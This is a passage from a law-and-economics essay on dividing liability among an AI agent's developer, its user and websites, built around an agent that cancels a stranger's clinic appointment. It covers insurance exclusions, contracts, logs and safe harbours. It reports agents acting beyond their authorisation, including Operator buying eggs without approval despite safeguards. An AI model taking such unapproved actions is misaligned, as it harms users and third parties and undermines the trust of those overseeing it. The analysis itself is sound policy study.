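To set the correct standard, a court has to judge the developer as if the platform had put its check in place. The developer's $3,000 safeguard would then have prevented only $600 of expected loss, so the Learned Hand test would not require it. But a court could easily judge the developer by the website as it really was. Without the check, the safeguard would have prevented $6,000 of expected loss, so the court would find the developer careless too and reduce the platform's share.

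That mistake is harmless when the check is cheap, because the platform needs to bear only a little over 10% of the loss to make the check worthwhile. The mistake matters more if the repair costs $8,500, which is still less than the $9,000 it saves. If a jury would wrongly put 20% of the fault on a careful user, and the state uses several liability, the platform expects to pay only $8,000 without the repair, so it doesn't make the repair.

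### The loss that remains

Even with the check, a 1% chance of the loss remains. Under negligence, the patient bears it because nobody was careless. Carbonara and colleagues call this the residual loss, and point out that it affects how much of a risky activity people do, an amount courts rarely judge. Suppose users start sending agents to look for appointments all night, and this doubles the remaining risk to 2%. Patients then bear another $1,000 of expected loss, and neither the users nor the developer has a financial reason to cut back.

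According to Carbonara and colleagues, recent research shows that the law can share losses without weakening anyone's care if it shares only those that occur when everybody was careful, since a party that stops taking care loses the benefit of sharing. Economists had long objected that sharing would weaken care. Carbonara and colleagues' model has one injurer and one victim, who can both do less of the activity, but a sick patient can't sensibly make fewer appointments. Leaving her with the losses that remain when everybody was careful therefore doesn't prevent much. That is a decent argument for making the developer or the platform bear them, provided that careless parties still pay more than careful ones.

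### A platform with $5,000

All of these results assume that the parties can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause a $100,000 loss. For that person, being liable for $100,000 is no worse than being liable for $30,000, so they take too little care.

If the clinic's platform has only $5,000, skipping the check gives it a 10% chance each year of losing $5,000, an average loss of $500 a year. The check costs $1,000, so the platform skips it. Giving the platform a larger share of the liability wouldn't change this, because it can't lose more than it owns.

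Shavell also found that the problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care removes all liability under negligence but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability. The table shows how much each party must own before its precaution is worthwhile. It assumes that nobody else takes care, that each party would bear the whole loss, that a court applying negligence would require the precaution, and that paying for care doesn't use up the assets at risk.

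| Party | Assets needed under negligence | Assets needed under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | $10,000 | about $11,100 |
| User | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Developer | $30,000 | $50,000 |

A user with $30,000 would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability.

One party's lack of money can also change how another behaves. Under several liability, a solvent platform with a fixed 10% share omits the check. Under joint and several liability, the same platform must pay the full $100,000 if the user and the developer have no money, so it adds the check. This is consistent with *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, which says the rule usually makes a claim worth more and so affects how much care defendants take.

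But joint and several liability can remove the remaining defendant's reason to take care if it can't pay the whole loss. Suppose a platform has $50,000 and a 50% share of the liability, and could install a system that quickly restores cancelled appointments, reducing the patient's loss from $100,000 to $60,000. Under several liability, the system would cut the platform's bill from $50,000 to $30,000. Under joint and several liability, if nobody else can pay, the platform would owe $60,000 instead of $100,000. It would lose its entire $50,000 either way, so it gains nothing by installing the system. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which one party's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is always better when defendants have limited money.

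### One safeguard for 1,000 platforms

So far, the developer has paid $3,000 to protect one clinic. But a developer can write a safeguard once and use it everywhere. If the agent visits 1,000 platforms like the clinic's, the safeguard costs $3 per platform, and the best result changes:

| Who takes care | Total cost per platform |
| --- | --- |
| Platform only | $2,000 |
| Developer only | $4,003 |
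| Platform and developer | $1,403 |
| All three | $3,203 |

Both the platform and the developer should now take care. The total of $1,403 consists of $1,000 for the check, $3 for the safeguard and $400 of remaining expected loss. The user should still do nothing, because approval would cost $2,000 and prevent only $200 of expected loss.

The developer's safeguard prevents at least $600 of expected loss per platform, so the developer now needs to bear a fixed share of only just over 0.5% to have a reason to use it. A large developer still has that reason even if jurors shift much of the agent's blame to the user.

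Once the developer has cut the yearly chance to 4%, however, the check prevents only $3,600 of expected loss, so the platform needs a share of about 28%, instead of 11%, to have a reason to add it. A platform with a 20% share would add the check if the developer did nothing, but not after the developer has acted. A shared safeguard could therefore make some websites less careful.

Negligence avoids this too. Suppose a jury would put 95% of the fault on the developer and 5% on the platform if both were careless. The platform would expect to pay only $500 and would rather skip the check, but the developer would face $9,500 per platform and would rather spend $3 to be careful. Once the developer is careful, the platform is the only careless party and would have to pay the whole remaining $4,000, so it adds the check. This works even if the jury wrongly blames the careful developer for part of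 the loss, as long as the platform bears more than 25% of that $4,000.

### The assumptions that matter

The result that both parties should take precautions depends most on the assumption that the precautions' effects multiply. If the developer's safeguard catches only cancellations that the platform's check would have stopped anyway, it adds nothing, and the total with both precautions would be $2,003, slightly worse than with the platform's check alone. For both to be worthwhile, the developer's safeguard needs to catch mistakes that the platform's check misses, such as the agent accidentally cancelling the user's own appointment.

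The safeguard may also have a cost per platform that doesn't shrink with scale. Writing the code takes a developer the same time for one platform as for 1,000, but every blocked or delayed booking annoys another user. If this friction costs more than $597 a year per platform, it exceeds the safeguard's benefit at platforms that have the check.

Not every website is at risk, either. Suppose that agents could cause this loss at only ten of the 1,000 platforms, because the other 990 don't let anyone cancel online. If all ten added the check, the safeguard would cost $3,000 and prevent $6,000 of expected loss in total, which is worthwhile but no longer an easy decision. If none of them added the check, the safeguard would prevent $60,000.

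The platform's cost could also fall. If one software supplier serves 100 clinics and codes the check once for $1,000, the cost is $10 per clinic, which makes leaving the check out even harder to defend.

### Terms of service and licences

Contracts can undo a split of liability that looks sensible in court. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay mostly sceptical of tort liability for software, explains that developers offer software "as-is" and disclaim liability in terms users can't negotiate. American courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but software makers have largely kept theirs.

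Such terms don't bind the patient, but a clause that makes the user reimburse the developer can still make the developer less careful. If every user could pay, the developer would recover its whole 30% and have no financial reason to add even a $3 safeguard. If it could collect from only one user in 20, it would keep almost all of its financial incentive to add one.

The clause would do little to make the user more careful. It raises his share from 20% to 50%, which is enough to make approval worthwhile if nobody else takes care. But he probably hasn't read the clause, and once the platform adds its check, approval would take $2,000 of effort and save him only $250.

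Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face large claims when agents cause harm while acting for users, and that it was unsure how much its contracts would protect it. That uncertainty is probably good for safety, since a developer that doubts its contracts will protect it has more reason to prevent the harm.

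Open-source licences usually disclaim liability too. This hardly affects how careful a volunteer with few assets is, because the threat of a lawsuit was never much of an incentive. It matters more when a wealthy company releases a framework for free, because the licence may stop users from suing over their own losses. If it does, only claims by outsiders such as the patient give the company a legal reason to choose safer default settings.

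### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Insurance can pay a victim when the defendant can't, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

Compulsory insurance would force the $5,000 platform to add the check or shut down. If the premium equalled the expected loss, full cover would cost $10,000 a year without the check, which the platform can't afford, and $1,000 with it. The platform would then pay a total of $2,000 a year for the check and the insurance. It would never choose this voluntarily, because doing nothing costs it only $500 on average.

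Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that asset requirements can also keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. A volunteer who runs a useful booking page for a charity clinic might not have $2,000. Compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how much care is taken. An insurer could test the platform's check with two dummy accounts. It could also run an agent on test websites, although the next model update might change the results. It has almost no way to tell whether a user reads an approval request before clicking "yes".

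Meanwhile, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses simply because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

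- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation).
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with a business's products and finished work.

The first exclusion could affect the clinic even if it uses no AI. It excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, and courts often read that phrase broadly. The clinic's insurer might argue that the patient's illness arose out of the user's agent, even though the flaw was in ordinary booking software. The clinic could then lose cover for the kind of incident that agents make more likely. The third exclusion could also leave the software supplier without cover. Either might still have cover under a cyber or professional policy.

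Some insurers go further. According to Rough Notes' paraphrase, W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion rules out claims over products and services that incorporate AI, inadequate AI policies or training, and even the failure to detect AI content from third parties. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force and no replacement product from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers.

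Insurers reasonably worry because, as Lyons points out, one faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and there is little loss history to help set a price. If one update to a popular agent led to cancellations at 1,000 clinics, the losses would reach $100 million. Anthropic raises a similar concern about much larger events in its share-offering documents. It warns that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale" (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026) and that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

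The insurance exclusions may make a wealthy platform more careful, because an uninsured platform has to pay for its own mistakes. They mostly harm the victims of platforms that can't pay, and smaller firms that lose an insurer who might have told them to fix flaws in their systems.

The user may be better insured than the clinic. Household policies often include personal liability cover for injuring other people or damaging their property, according to Fortune, while the new standard exclusions apply to business policies. The patient's worsened illness is an injury, so the user's insurer might pay his $20,000 share. It probably wouldn't pay if the patient had lost only a contract.

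### Losses too small to sue over

Liability influences behaviour only if victims claim. A platform with a fixed 50% share adds its check only if more than about 22% of victims recover compensation, because half of $9,000 is $4,500 and the check costs $1,000. For a developer with a 30% share that spreads the cost of its safeguard over 1,000 platforms, the threshold is below 2%, even if every platform has added its check.

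For small losses, the fraction may be close to zero. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs, though he hadn't authorised a purchase and OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved transactions. If the same thing happened to 100,000 people, they would lose about $3.1 million, and probably none of them would hire a lawyer. A class action could combine the claims, but each user would have given different instructions, and terms of service often require people to bring disputes individually.

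The reporter was also the user, so his own fault would count against him. Haykel lists five American jurisdictions, including Virginia and the District of Columbia, where any fault by the claimant bars a claim. The stranger at the gym wasn't at fault, but had even less to gain from suing. Regulators can deal with losses like these better, because one penalty can reflect thousands of them.

### Missing logs

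The clinic patient's loss is large enough to sue over, but she needs evidence. Herbosch notes that victims know far less about an AI system than its developer does, and that the European Union considered but dropped a rule presuming a causal link between a defendant's fault and harm from AI. The EU's new product-liability rules do contain some presumptions. If victims can't prove their cases, they bear the loss and developers have less reason to prevent it.

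The developer may even gain by keeping poor records. Suppose the patient has a 20% chance of proving her case without the agent's logs and an 80% chance with them. For a developer with a $30,000 share, keeping logs raises the expected payment from $6,000 to $24,000 per incident. The incentive reverses if a court presumes fault whenever logs are missing. If that raised the patient's chance of winning without logs to 90%, the developer would expect to pay $27,000 without them, compared with $24,000 with them.

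Haykel proposes a broader presumption. If the patient showed that she was injured because the agent departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practices, the developer would have to prove that it had complied or had used reasonable safeguards. But the industry has few agreed standards for agents, so Haykel would also require more openness about safety methods to give courts something to compare a developer with.

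Even a good log may show that the agent sent a cancellation at 8.48 pm without showing why. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement may work poorly for agents whose decisions people can't interpret and that act at great speed and scale. A log of instructions is still enough for the clinic to show that the agent cancelled a stranger's appointment without asking. But an expert would need access to the model to work out whether different training would have prevented it.

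### Whether liability would deter useful agents

Hyperdimensional argues that limited liability helped many American technologies succeed, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile-phone towers and the internet. Its main concern, more than the cost of any one claim, is that judges and juries can expand liability over time without a vote and make large awards to a few lucky claimants. A developer can't budget for a standard of care that nobody has written down, so it might make the agent ask for approval at every click, which would leave the agent nearly useless, or decide not to release it.

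Herbosch argues that early use of AI can produce benefits for society that neither the developer nor its present customers receive, such as safer systems later. If developers pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, they may hold back worthwhile products.

Strict liability for the developer could drive a worthwhile agent off the market only if the agent's benefits go to people who don't pay for it, and it is hard to see many such benefits in appointment bookings. Suppose an agent is worth $3,000 a year to the clinic's users, the developer earns $300 from them, and the expected loss is $400 when the platform and the developer both take care. A developer strictly liable for the whole loss would lose money at that price and might withdraw the agent, even though the total cost of $1,403 is well below the benefit. But it could instead raise its price, and users who get $3,000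 of value would probably pay another $150.

It is also mainly an argument against strict liability, because under a well-set negligence standard a careful developer pays none of the $400. The remaining fear, that courts will set the standard badly, is reasonable while they have decided so few cases.

Supporters of liability can also argue that it should deter some agents, because a developer should fix an agent that does more harm than good or keep it off the market. Liability may even help good agents spread, since a clinic that knows who will pay for an agent's mistakes has less reason to ban agents. Hyperdimensional quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that companies can't deploy powerful AI unless a person stands behind it, and that no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

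One compromise is a safe harbour, which protects a developer from lawsuits if it follows approved practices. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers, giving them a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This would remove much of the uncertainty. Haykel objects that certifiers who need paying clients may compete by being lenient, that audits can quickly go out of date, and that reckless developers could choose not to take part. Operator bought the eggs after OpenAI had judged it safe enough for a limited release. A safe harbour for booking agents would be more convincing if certification required tests on websites with common flaws, but the patient would still lose her claim against a certified developer whose agent failed.

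Hyperdimensional favors having AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers, with a shield against tort claims in return. The main weakness, which a reader points out in a comment on the essay, is that an injured stranger has no contract with the developer. The essay does suggest that these contracts could include compensation for third parties. If lawmakers required full compensation, the clinic patient might get her money sooner than in court. But neither the developer nor its customer would have much reason to be generous to her if lawmakers let them set the amount.
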